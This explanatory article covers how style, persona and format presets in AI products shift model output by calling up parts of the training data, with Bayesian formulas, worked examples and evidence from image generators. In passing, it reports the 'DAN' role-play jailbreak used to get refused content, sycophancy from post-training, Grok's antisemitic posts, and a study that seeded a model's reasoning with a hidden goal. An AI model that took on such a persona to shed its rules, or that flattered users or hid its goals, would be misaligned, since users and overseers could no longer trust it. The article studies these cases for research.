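# How style, persona and format instructions in AI products change which training data a model draws on

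## Models, training data and product instructions

Companies that build products on AI models usually add their own instructions to the user's words. Many of these are *style constraints*, which are product-level instructions or presets that fix the style, persona or format of a model's output, such as "draw in cartoon style", "answer as a sarcastic assistant" or "put the reply in a table". A style constraint can also change the content of the output in ways the developer never asked for. The usual explanation is that when certain content often appeared with a style in the training data, asking for that style tends to produce that content too.

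A harmless example comes from ChatGPT, whose users could choose a "Nerdy" personality until March 2026. OpenAI's prompt for it described a playful, wise mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. The published part of that prompt does not mention goblins. Yet according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" in them. The word was therefore nearly eighty times as frequent per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI traced the habit largely to rewards it had used in training that personality, so the prompt was not the only cause.

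### Pretraining and post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, including web pages, books, forum threads and program code. They train it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with the line "to be or not to". If the model assigns a high probability to "the" as the next word, its error is large, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make "be" more likely and "the" less likely. Repeating this step many times produces a *base model*, a model that has been through pretraining only.

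A model can predict text more easily if it can work out what kind of text it is and who wrote it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes giving the base version of Llama 3.1 405B 143 words of a recent article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The model, which dates from 2024 and could not have seen the article, recognised Lee as the author. Layout also affects what a model predicts. Given only a question about the capital of France, a base model may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz sheet. Researchers found that the model would answer the question if they labelled it as a user's and added a label for an assistant's reply.

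Image generators go through a comparable stage, usually on captioned pictures, and they also learn whatever the pictures have in common. CSET describes an early system that learned to turn horses into zebras but also put stripes on their riders. More varied training pictures, with riders on both animals, would probably have prevented this.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. According to Understanding AI, the company first trained the model on human-written chat sessions, then hired 40 contractors to rank alternative responses and used the rankings for reinforcement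 learning. Rewards can also reinforce behaviour that their designers did not intend. CSET notes that changes in post-training made ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025 and that OpenAI rolled the model back.

A *persona* is the character a model speaks as. A prompt can assign one, and post-training gives the model a default. The first ChatGPT had a minimal persona. Its instructions began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI". In January 2023 OpenAI changed the opening to address the model as ChatGPT, and ChatGPT became a character with its own traits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later made shaping the persona a deliberate stage of training and called it character training.

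Post-training makes a model less likely to use some of what it learned earlier, but does not remove it. In December 2022, users found that they could get ChatGPT to supply illicit content that OpenAI had trained it to refuse by asking it to play "DAN", a character free of all rules. Understanding AI reports that developers have since mostly stopped casual users from doing this, partly by training models on large collections of such prompts, but that experts still can.

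### The path of a request through a chatbot

If a ChatGPT user has chosen the "Cynical" personality and asks whether ants farm fungi, the model receives much more than the question.

The *system prompt* is text that the developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, divides this text into "system" messages, written by OpenAI, and "developer" messages, written by whoever builds the application. People usually call both the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over the user's, when instructions conflict.

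The persona setting also reaches the model as text. A user who picked the Nerdy personality from a menu was in effect inserting a paragraph into the system prompt. The model receives saved memories and the user's own standing instructions as well, and these can conflict with the persona. OpenAI warns on its help page for ChatGPT personalities that a saved preference for serious answers may mute the chosen persona's traits.

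The conversation may also include retrieved text. If the question calls for a web search, the model writes a message to the search tool, the software appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the updated conversation. Under the *Model Spec*, instructions in retrieved text have no authority, but the model still reads the text before predicting the next word.

The user's message and everything around it then form a single input, from which the model generates its answer token by token. At each step the software picks from the likely candidates, and CSET notes that the rule for picking can by itself make a model seem more cautious or more creative. The resulting reply says, roughly, that ants are "weirdly good at it" and have farmed for millions of years, while most people cannot keep a houseplant alive. The user typically sees only the question, the answer and perhaps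 some tool results.

It can be hard to establish how much hidden text a product uses, even when its maker publishes that text. Anthropic posts the core system prompt for its Claude apps, but the programmer Simon Willison could not find a section in it that he knew to be in use. Claude's explanation was that the core prompt is followed by further blocks for whichever features are switched on, such as memory, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished.

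### The path of a request through an image generator

Earlier image generators passed the user's words through a fixed text encoder, which turns a caption into numbers and takes no instructions. Many current systems instead use a language model with a system prompt.

OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* gives a simple example of a language model rewriting a request before the image model starts. A user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, makes both animals cute and friendly, and calls for a "warm, heartwarming style", which the user had not mentioned. Developers can read the revised prompt in the data returned with the picture. But for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, on the Azure cloud, Microsoft told developers in *Prompt transformation* that they could neither disable nor customise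 the rewriting. The rewriting also varied from run to run, so one request could lead to many different images.

Other systems never write a new sentence. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, describe the general arrangement with two formulas, here slightly simplified:

$$e = f(u;\, s), \qquad x = g(e,\, \varepsilon)$$

The language model $f$ takes the user's prompt $u$ and the system prompt $s$ and produces an embedding $e$, a list of numbers that represents the request. The image generator $g$ turns the embedding and random noise $\varepsilon$ into the picture $x$. Changing $s$ changes $e$, which changes the picture even if the user types the same words. This is true whether or not there is any rewritten text for a person to inspect.

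The four default system prompts that Park and colleagues print differ a good deal. SANA1.5's developers ask for an "Enhanced prompt" and include a worked example, in which a sleeping cat becomes a small, fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill among pots of red flowers. Qwen-Image's developers wrote one sentence about describing the colour, shape, size, texture and position of objects. FLUX.2's developers ask for structured responses "without speculation", and OmniGen2's ask for little more than high-quality images. All four prompts are instructions about manner that the user did not write, though none is a style preset such as "cartoon" or "watercolour".

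### Style, persona and format

Style constraints come in three kinds. A *style* constraint in the narrow sense sets the look or tone of the output, such as a cartoon, a formal letter or a warmer voice. In December 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, each with "more", "less" and default settings (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). A *persona* constraint assigns a character, such as the nerdy mentor or the cynic. A *format* constraint fixes the layout, such as a template, a table or machine-readable data. The same ChatGPT update included a control for headers and lists. Anthropic has used its system prompt to steer Claude away from heavy formatting, in a section on lists and bullets that Breunig (2026) quotes in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, a comparison of two successive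 prompts.

Real presets tend to mix different kinds of instructions. A sample "Efficient" persona that OpenAI offers to developers sets the tone by banning greetings, emoji and emotional language, but also sets the format by recommending lists and tables. When such a preset changes the content of an answer, it may take some work to find out which part caused the change.

Developers accept some links between style and content. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the model should avoid swearing by default, but it treats a user's request to talk like a realistic pirate as implicitly lifting that default. A model trained on text about real pirates will have learned that they swore. The harder cases are those in which a character brings behavior the developer did not foresee.

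### Base model, underlying model and deployed configuration

A *base model* has had no post-training. The *underlying model* is the trained model behind a product, including its post-training but not the product's own instructions, tools and filters. Users interact with the *deployed configuration*, which is the underlying model together with the system prompt, presets, tools and filters. People often use "base model" for any model that something else is built on, which blurs a distinction that matters for tracing unwanted content. Park and colleagues, for instance, use the label in a table of image-quality scores for complete image systems before adding their fix.

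Different products can use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of its page for that prompt, states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model and that Fable has additional safety measures. A product can also use more than one model. In another prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that a safeguard may have redirected a user's query from Fable to Opus 5, and that the user may be confused about this.

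A product can behave differently from the model it runs on. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, many users of the product noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. According to CSET, these refusals disappeared when people downloaded the model and ran it themselves, because they came from a layer around the model. OpenAI makes the same distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it writes that the *Model Spec* covers "the model, not the entire product", and that memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement are further layers.

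Accessing the underlying model from outside is also not simple. Developers who call OpenAI's models through its programming interface may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system message. ChatGPT's "Default" personality is still a personality, which OpenAI describes as clear and neutral. A tester has to set up a *default configuration* in the stricter sense, meaning the model run with no added style constraint.

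### Why developers impose style constraints

A bank and a games company may use the same underlying model but want it to sound different. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, recommends a formal persona for legal and financial work and a terse one for coding tools, where long-winded answers cost money. The guide treats personality as a way to keep behaviour consistent and in line with what users expect and the business needs.

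Companies also use style and persona instructions to keep users engaged. Understanding AI reports that xAI blamed a set of instructions for its Grok bot's antisemitic posts on X in July 2025, including one to "keep it engaging". Format instructions are more practical, because people want to skim answers and software that uses a model's output generally needs it in an exact layout.

Some product instructions also serve safety. OpenAI's sample "Fact-Based" persona combines a plain-spoken tone with instructions not to invent facts, numbers or sources, and the company keeps its system-level rules adjustable partly so that they can vary with a user's age. Developers also write instructions to correct habits that models picked up in training. OpenAI added a line against mentioning goblins to the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, because GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found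 the cause of the habit. Breunig similarly interprets the changes in Claude's prompts as adjustments to each new model's quirks.

Developers who work like this assume that they can change a model's manner without changing the content of its answers. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that a personality changes how the product communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. The sample answers on the same help page fit that description loosely. In one example, a user worries because someone read their message an hour ago and has not replied. The Professional answer is that they are probably overthinking it, while the Efficient answer is that nobody can draw a conclusion without more data. The Friendly answer to a question about teaching a raccoon to play tennis is that the best result would be a "fuzzy chaos gremlin". These are single samples, and a model's answers vary between runs, so measuring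 the effect of each preset would take many runs with and without it.

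## What it means to draw on a part of the training data

A model trained on the web has learned from encyclopedia entries, advertisements, forum quarrels and film scripts. Each of these is a *subdistribution*, a part of the training data whose examples share a source, genre or purpose. Mathematically, it is the probability distribution of that part alone. Editorial cartoons, for example, have both a typical look and typical content, such as politicians, coffins and missiles.

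A *latent association* is a learned link between a style and some content that shows only when a prompt calls up the style. A model has one if it produces the content more often with the style than without it, the style does not itself ask for the content, and the difference arises because the style and content occurred together in the training data. Running the model many times is enough to measure the difference in frequency, but establishing its cause is much harder.

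"Drawing on" a part of the training data is a figure of speech, because a model does not look up documents when it answers. Every training document adjusts the same set of numerical weights, and only those adjustments remain. A model draws on editorial cartoons, for example, if its output probabilities move towards those of editorial cartoons. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who delete their writing from the web therefore do not remove it from models that have already learned from it.

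### The mixture formula

The usual way to make this precise is to treat the model's output as a weighted average over possible sources:

$$P(y \mid x, s) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, s, z)\; P(z \mid x, s)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s$ is the style, $y$ is the output or some feature of it, and $z$ is the kind of source the model has inferred. $P(y \mid x, s, z)$ is the chance of the output if it came from source $z$. $P(z \mid x, s)$ is the weight the model gives that source once it has the request and the style. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the weights:

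$$P(z \mid x, s) = \frac{P(s \mid x, z)\; P(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z'} P(s \mid x, z')\; P(z' \mid x)}$$

$P(z \mid x)$ is the prior, the weight a source $z$ has before the style is considered. $P(s \mid x, z)$ is the likelihood, or how well the style $s$ fits that source.

To illustrate how large this effect can be, suppose an image generator has learned from three kinds of pictures, and a user asks it for a picture of a man at a desk.

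| Source | Prior weight | Pictures with a weapon | Likelihood of "cartoon" | Weight after "cartoon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photos | 0.80 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| Children's illustrations | 0.15 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.596 |
| Editorial cartoons | 0.05 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.298 |

With no style instruction, the chance of a weapon is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 2.45%. Suppose the developer adds the word "cartoon". Multiplying each prior weight by its likelihood gives 0.016, 0.090 and 0.045, which add up to 0.151. Dividing each product by that total gives the new weights in the last column. Although nobody mentioned weapons, the chance of one nearly quadruples to 0.106 × 0.01 + 0.596 × 0.01 + 0.298 × 0.30, or about 9.6%.

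Children's illustrations now have twice the weight of editorial cartoons, so a developer who looked at a few outputs would probably see harmless pictures. But more than nine-tenths of the weapons come from editorial cartoons.

A style instruction raises the chance of some content only if, on average, the sources that fit the style better also contain more of that content. If "cartoon" fitted all three sources equally well, their weights would not change and the chance would stay at 2.45%. It would also stay the same if weapons were equally common in all three.

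More words can reverse the effect. Suppose the developer adds "for a nursery wall", which has likelihoods of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.01 for the three sources. If we treat the phrase and the word "cartoon" as separate evidence, the chance of a weapon falls to about 1.3%, below where it started.

For simplicity, the example assumes that "cartoon" changes only the weights of the sources, but in the full formula a style can also change what happens within a source. Real image generators also use a setting called guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence, so their rates may not match a calculation like this one.

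### Where the formula comes from

The formula adapts one from Xie, Liang and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first such explanation of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 would complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although its developers had never trained it to learn from such lists.

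Xie and colleagues base their explanation on the coherence of documents. A Wikipedia biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model can predict the next words better if it infers that the text is a biography. The same inference helps with the list about Einstein and Gandhi. In their equation, the output is an average over hidden "concepts", each weighted by its probability given the prompt. The concept corresponds to $z$, and the whole prompt to $x$ and $s$ together.

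The proof that this works assumes an idealised setting, in which each training document comes from one of several simple random processes and the language model has learned the resulting distribution perfectly. As the prompt gains examples, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks to zero, provided the examples distinguish the concepts clearly enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. The prompt is odd because real documents seldom list unrelated people one after another.

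Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts, and these models learned from examples in the prompt. They failed to learn from the examples when the training data had only one concept, when its words followed one another at random, or when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. This suggests that a style constraint works only if the training data contains distinct kinds of source and the style points to one of them.

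In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) similarly argued that a model may need to infer what the writer believes and wants to predict the next word. That inference then shapes the text the model produces.

Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who had written which. After five statements of an article, a simple classifier reading the network's internal state could identify the type of author 98% of the time. He then set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, and 89% of what it wrote matched that type's beliefs, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself.

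### The argument and its premises

Applied to AI products, the argument runs as follows:

1. In the training data, some content occurs more often with some styles than with others.
2. Models infer the kind of source from cues in their input.
3. A style instruction is such a cue.
4. A style instruction therefore makes the content linked to that style likelier.

The formula is a rule of probability that holds however one divides up the sources, so it does not establish the conclusion by itself. The argument also requires that the weights a trained model gives the sources shift roughly as Bayes' rule predicts, and that its output then resembles the favoured source.

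#### Styles and content occurring together

Most people would agree that editorial cartoons contain more weapons than picture books, but this is hard to show for the data behind a given product. Desai and colleagues note that outsiders cannot search the pretraining data of the leading models, so for those models such claims usually rest on what the web is like in general or on indirect methods of tracing data.

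Sources also overlap, so there is no single correct list of values for $z$. A webcomic can be both political and suitable for children, and a photo agency may sell cartoons. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that this matters less than it seems. Putting each document's web address in front of it for most of pretraining helped a 1.6-billion-parameter model learn more from the same data. Site names, full page addresses and short machine-written topic labels all gave nearly the same benefit, and only bare endings such as "org" did clearly worse. Random strings worked as well as site names, as long as each site kept its own string, so the benefit evidently came from grouping the documents. Several groupings can be useful, and an analyst who picks one for the formula is choosing a convenient description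 of the data.

A more serious objection is that a model may learn to separate style from content. Image generators can draw a cartoon of an object that appeared only in photographs in their training data. Xie and colleagues suggested that text models might handle new combinations in a similar way, by learning meaning and form as separate parts of a concept. If an image generator separated style from content completely, "cartoon" would change the lines and colours and leave the chance of a weapon at 2.45%. How far a model separates them has to be tested, and probably varies from style to style. A style that appears with many kinds of content in the training data should be easier to separate than one that appears in a single genre.

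#### Recognising a source from cues

The base model that recognised Timothy B. Lee from 143 words had inferred its source, but it imitated him poorly when asked to continue the article. Understanding AI's writer suspected that the training data held too little of Lee's work, and noted that base models are much better at imitating broad types of character that recur.

In the formula's terms, the model gave the right source a high weight but predicted poorly what that source would produce. A product's style constraint will change the content only if the model both gives the right source a high weight and predicts its output well. Instructions such as "cartoon" or "sarcastic" call on broad types of source, which have far more training data than a single journalist does.

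Desai and colleagues have since tested recognition on a large scale. They gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. The models tested were post-trained, so the ability is not confined to base models.

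Recognition depended heavily on familiarity. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Extra reasoning helped little with the most familiar people but more with others. When Fable 5.2 went from its lowest reasoning effort to its highest, the share of comments it identified rose only from 88% to 89% for the Reddit users it rated as most familiar, but from 8% to 38% for those it rated as only slightly familiar. Models thus seem to need little reasoning to draw on common sources, as one would expect if a single word in a preset can call them up.

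A model can also recognize a person's writing in genres they haven't published in. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper says Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts, including some from high school.

In all these cases, though, somebody asked the model who the author was. A model might be able to answer that question without using the information when it writes an email or a story. Andreas's encyclopedia experiment comes closer to showing that a model does use it, because changing the network's internal record of the author changed what the network wrote.

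#### A style instruction as a cue

Gao and colleagues also tested whether naming a source changes a model's output. They drew 4,096 samples from a prompt containing only Wikipedia's address, and an automatic classifier rated the text as less toxic than text produced without the address. The effect appeared even in a model with ordinary pretraining, and it was stronger in the model that had seen addresses during training. On the same multiple-choice questions testing common sense, the model trained with addresses scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

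Addresses tailored to each test raised the ordinary model's average score only from 55.7% to 55.8%. A cue apparently works better if the training data regularly paired it with the text it labels. Picture captions often pair a style with its name, because people write "cartoon" under cartoons.

Andreas discusses an example closer to a persona instruction, in which a model answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. The model answered about 38% of them truthfully with a standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt also included a stated wish to be truthful, so the model may have been following an instruction as well as inferring what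 kind of author was writing.

Post-training makes this ambiguity worse. A base model uses the word "cartoon" only to predict what comes next. Developers train an assistant to follow instructions, so it may treat "draw a cartoon" purely as a command and not as evidence about where the picture supposedly comes from.

Evidence suggests that models process instructions differently from examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used either instructions or examples to set models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They then identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that mattered most for each method. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only seven in common in the smaller Llama models they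 examined, and four in the larger ones. The internal signals they extracted from instructions also worked better in post-trained models. Results on learning from examples may therefore not carry over to a line in a system prompt, although these tasks did not involve style, and an instruction could still lead a model to infer the same source through a different internal process.

Post-training also makes models worse at using a prompt as evidence about an unfamiliar source. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions. Many of the tasks required a model to infer what a particular source was like, for example to predict someone's survey answers from their earlier ones. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability, it helped more often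 than it hurt. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) had similarly found that models trained with human feedback predicted ordinary text less well than their base models, and concluded that the trained models no longer simply reproduce the distribution of their data.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave post-trained models up to 128 examples of how a certain persona would answer yes-or-no questions, such as one who believes that life has no meaning. They then predicted how often the model would answer in character, using Bayes' rule in this form:

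$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}$$

In this equation $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is everything else and $x$ is now the set of examples. The first term on the right is the model's initial leaning, and the second is the evidence from the examples, with each example adding somewhat less than the one before. The model's behaviour followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then abruptly, then levelling off. On held-out data, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did.

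So these models still treated a prompt as evidence about a persona after post-training. The curve also suggests why a small change to a long persona prompt could have a large effect, if the prompt had brought the model close to the steep part. But the evidence came from examples, and a style preset is often a single line. The researchers also fitted the equation to the model's behaviour, so a close match shows that the equation describes the answers well, but not that the model performs the calculation.

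Other findings count against an exact Bayesian reading. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that a learner should not be able to predict which way its own forecast will move before new data arrive. A Bayesian learner must satisfy it whenever the order of the data carries no information. In Xie and colleagues' own experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) sums up a compromise, that models are Bayesian on average but not in each individual case. For product testing, it is sensible to use the formula to predict which way content will shift and to measure the size of the shift.

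Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a version of the mixture account for assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a prompt conditions a model on a kind of text, and that post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, without changing that basic picture. As evidence, they cite a case in which researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. The opening words apparently led the model to draw on pretraining material. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Starting a model's reasoning for it is also a stronger intervention than asking for a tone of voice.

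The premise about instructions is the weakest of the three. Cues that name or imitate a source clearly shift content in both base and post-trained models. A short style instruction may or may not act in the same way, and finding out requires ruling out other explanations for each product.

### Rival explanations

#### Literal compliance

In *literal compliance*, a model produces content because the instruction, in its ordinary meaning, calls for it. If a user requests a poster in the style of a horror film and gets blood, the request explains the result without any theory about which training data the model drew on. xAI blamed its Grok bot's antisemitic posts on instructions that included a description of the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Some offensive content is a fairly direct response to that description, but praise for Hitler goes well beyond it.

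A tester can separate compliance from the mixture account by looking for content that no reasonable reading of the instruction requires. The tester can show people only the instruction and the request, and have them list what a good answer might contain. If nobody lists weapons but they become four times as common in the output, compliance explains little of the increase. The tester can also reword the instruction. "Cartoon" and "a drawing with bold outlines and flat colours" describe much the same picture, so compliance predicts similar content, while the mixture account predicts a difference if one wording fits editorial cartoons better than the other. Adding "no weapons" is a poor test because weapons should become rarer under either explanation.

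Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to training. Insecure code is evidence that whoever wrote it is malicious if it was slipped into an ordinary answer, but not if a user explicitly requested it.

#### Copying from the context

In *copying from the context*, the model takes content from its input, such as an example in the system prompt, a retrieved page or an earlier reply. If users asked the image system SANA1.5 for a cat and kept getting red flowers as well, the likely cause would be the example in its system prompt of a cat among red flowers.

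A tester can make the flowers in the example blue without changing the style instruction. If the flowers in the pictures also turn blue, the model is copying the example. If a style instruction changes the content when nothing else is in the context, copying cannot be the cause.

The Grok incident is a natural comparison of this kind. According to Understanding AI, the bot on X had access to a live feed of users' posts. After its stated preference for the name "MechaHitler" attracted attention there, it began using the name in other conversations. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in this way, perhaps because it lacked that feed. The feed may well have reinforced the behaviour, but it does not explain how the behaviour started.

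The boundary between copying from the prompt and drawing on training data is less sharp when text in the prompt also acts as evidence about a source. If the model has inferred a source, its output should include other content typical of that source that was not in the prompt, which copying would not produce. In the prompt with questions answered by Professor Smith, the examples dealt with unrelated matters, so the model could not have copied its better answers from them.

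#### A habit reinforced by reward

In a *habit reinforced by reward*, the content is common because post-training made it so, whatever the pretraining data were like. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard formula for the ideal result of training with rewards, when a penalty keeps the model from straying too far from its starting point:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

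The starting model's probability for an answer is $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the reward is $r$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher reward. Training multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, so small differences in reward can become large differences in behaviour. Suppose a model uses a certain joke in 1% of its answers, and answers with the joke get slightly more reward. If $\beta$ times the difference in reward is 3, the odds of the joke rise about twentyfold, and it appears in roughly 17% of answers.

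Such a habit shows up even on neutral prompts, whereas a latent association should be nearly invisible there and appear when the style is present. Dierking and colleagues used several methods, including rewards, to train models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models came to favour that side on prompts that specified no perspective, and also on questions about work and family, two areas the researchers had kept out of training.

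This test fails if the developer gave the reward only under a particular style. For example, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" was concentrated in its Nerdy personality. That could have happened because the word was common in playful, bookish training text, but OpenAI traced it largely to rewards. To distinguish these causes, a tester needs versions of the model from before and after reward training. If the style already brings out the content in the earlier version, rewards did not create the link, but they probably did if it appears only in the later version.

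Pretraining and rewards can also act together. The reward formula multiplies probabilities the model already had, so it can amplify a weak association from pretraining into a frequent behavior. It is then useful to measure how much of the difference between the styled and unstyled outputs existed before the rewards and how much appeared afterwards.

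## Style presets and hidden instructions in image generators

Rewards amplify an association once, during training. In image generators, guidance can amplify it again each time someone makes a picture, because guidance acts on the whole prompt, including any hidden style words a developer has added.

### How text steers a diffusion model

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and have a network predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise, predicts which part is noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this until a picture remains. The network predicts different noise for "cartoon" than for "photograph", and over many steps these small differences add up to a different picture.

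Developers usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2021. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes how it works. During training, developers drop the caption at random, so that the network learns to make predictions both with and without one. During generation, the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

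$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is a blank prompt and $\gamma$ is the guidance weight. With a weight of 1, the blank-prompt prediction cancels out, leaving only the prediction for the prompt. A weight above 1 pushes the picture further toward the prompt and away from what the network would have drawn without one.

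The usual interpretation is that guidance sharpens the distribution of pictures:

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \varnothing)}\right)^{\gamma - 1}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals $P(c \mid x)/P(c)$, so it is high for pictures that strongly suggest the prompt. If the prompt is "cartoon", a weight above 1 favours the pictures that are most recognisably cartoons. The formula applies to the whole picture, so it also favours whatever else those cartoons tend to show.

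The earlier example of a man at a desk, where adding "cartoon" raised the chance of a weapon to 9.6%, illustrates the size of the effect. If guidance exaggerates the difference between the requests with and without "cartoon", and each picture clearly belongs to one source, then each source's weight is proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood raised to the power $\gamma$.

| Guidance weight | Weight of children's illustrations | Weight of editorial cartoons | Chance of a weapon |
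|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 21.8% |

Editorial cartoons overtake children's illustrations because "cartoon" fits them somewhat better (0.9 against 0.6) and guidance compounds that advantage. If "cartoon" had fit children's illustrations better, guidance would have made weapons rarer.

A real system usually compares the prompt with a blank one, so it exaggerates "man" and "desk" as well as "cartoon". The sharpened distribution also only approximates what guidance produces. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that neither of two standard ways of running a diffusion model with guidance produces that distribution. They found that guidance behaves like a process that alternates between removing noise and sharpening. The formula can therefore predict the direction of guidance's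 effect reasonably well, but not exact rates.

According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), guidance weights above 1 make pictures follow the prompt more closely but also often reduce their variety and oversaturate their colours.

### System prompts and the people in the picture

Park and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence that hidden product text affects pictures. Their evidence concerns product instructions broadly, not just artistic style, because developers wrote the system prompts to get fuller descriptions and better pictures.

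Park and colleagues built a set of 1,024 prompts, called CompBias, from 256 occupations. Each occupation appears at four levels of complexity:

- the bare occupation, such as "a botanist"
- the occupation with one demographic attribute, such as "an Asian botanist"
- the same with an action added, such as listening to music
- a long description that a language model expanded from the bare occupation.

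They gave these prompts to eight image models. Four process the prompt with a language model (SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2), and four use older text encoders (two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext). Each model made ten pictures per prompt, or 10,240 in total. They then used another AI model, Llama 3.2, to label the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the pictures.

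The bias score measures how far the resulting mix is from an even split across the categories, from 0 (an even split) to 1 (the greatest possible skew). Park and colleagues did not score any attribute that the prompt specified, so for "a male computer programmer" they scored only age, ethnicity and appearance.

An even split is a demanding standard. The researchers used three gender categories, so equal numbers of men and women would still score above zero. Pictures of people at work also mostly show adults, which helps explain why Qwen-Image scored 0.978 for age. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the right standard depends on the context. The scores are more useful for comparing two settings of one model than for measuring how unfair a model is.

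#### Comparing the two groups of models

Image generators with a language model scored higher on average at every level of complexity, but the gap was small for some models and depended on the judge. With InternVL3 as the judge, SANA1.5 averaged 0.862 and FLUX.1-Kontext, which has no language model, averaged 0.842. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1-Kontext scored higher, at 0.886 to SANA1.5's 0.859. The two groups presumably also differ in training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of system prompts.

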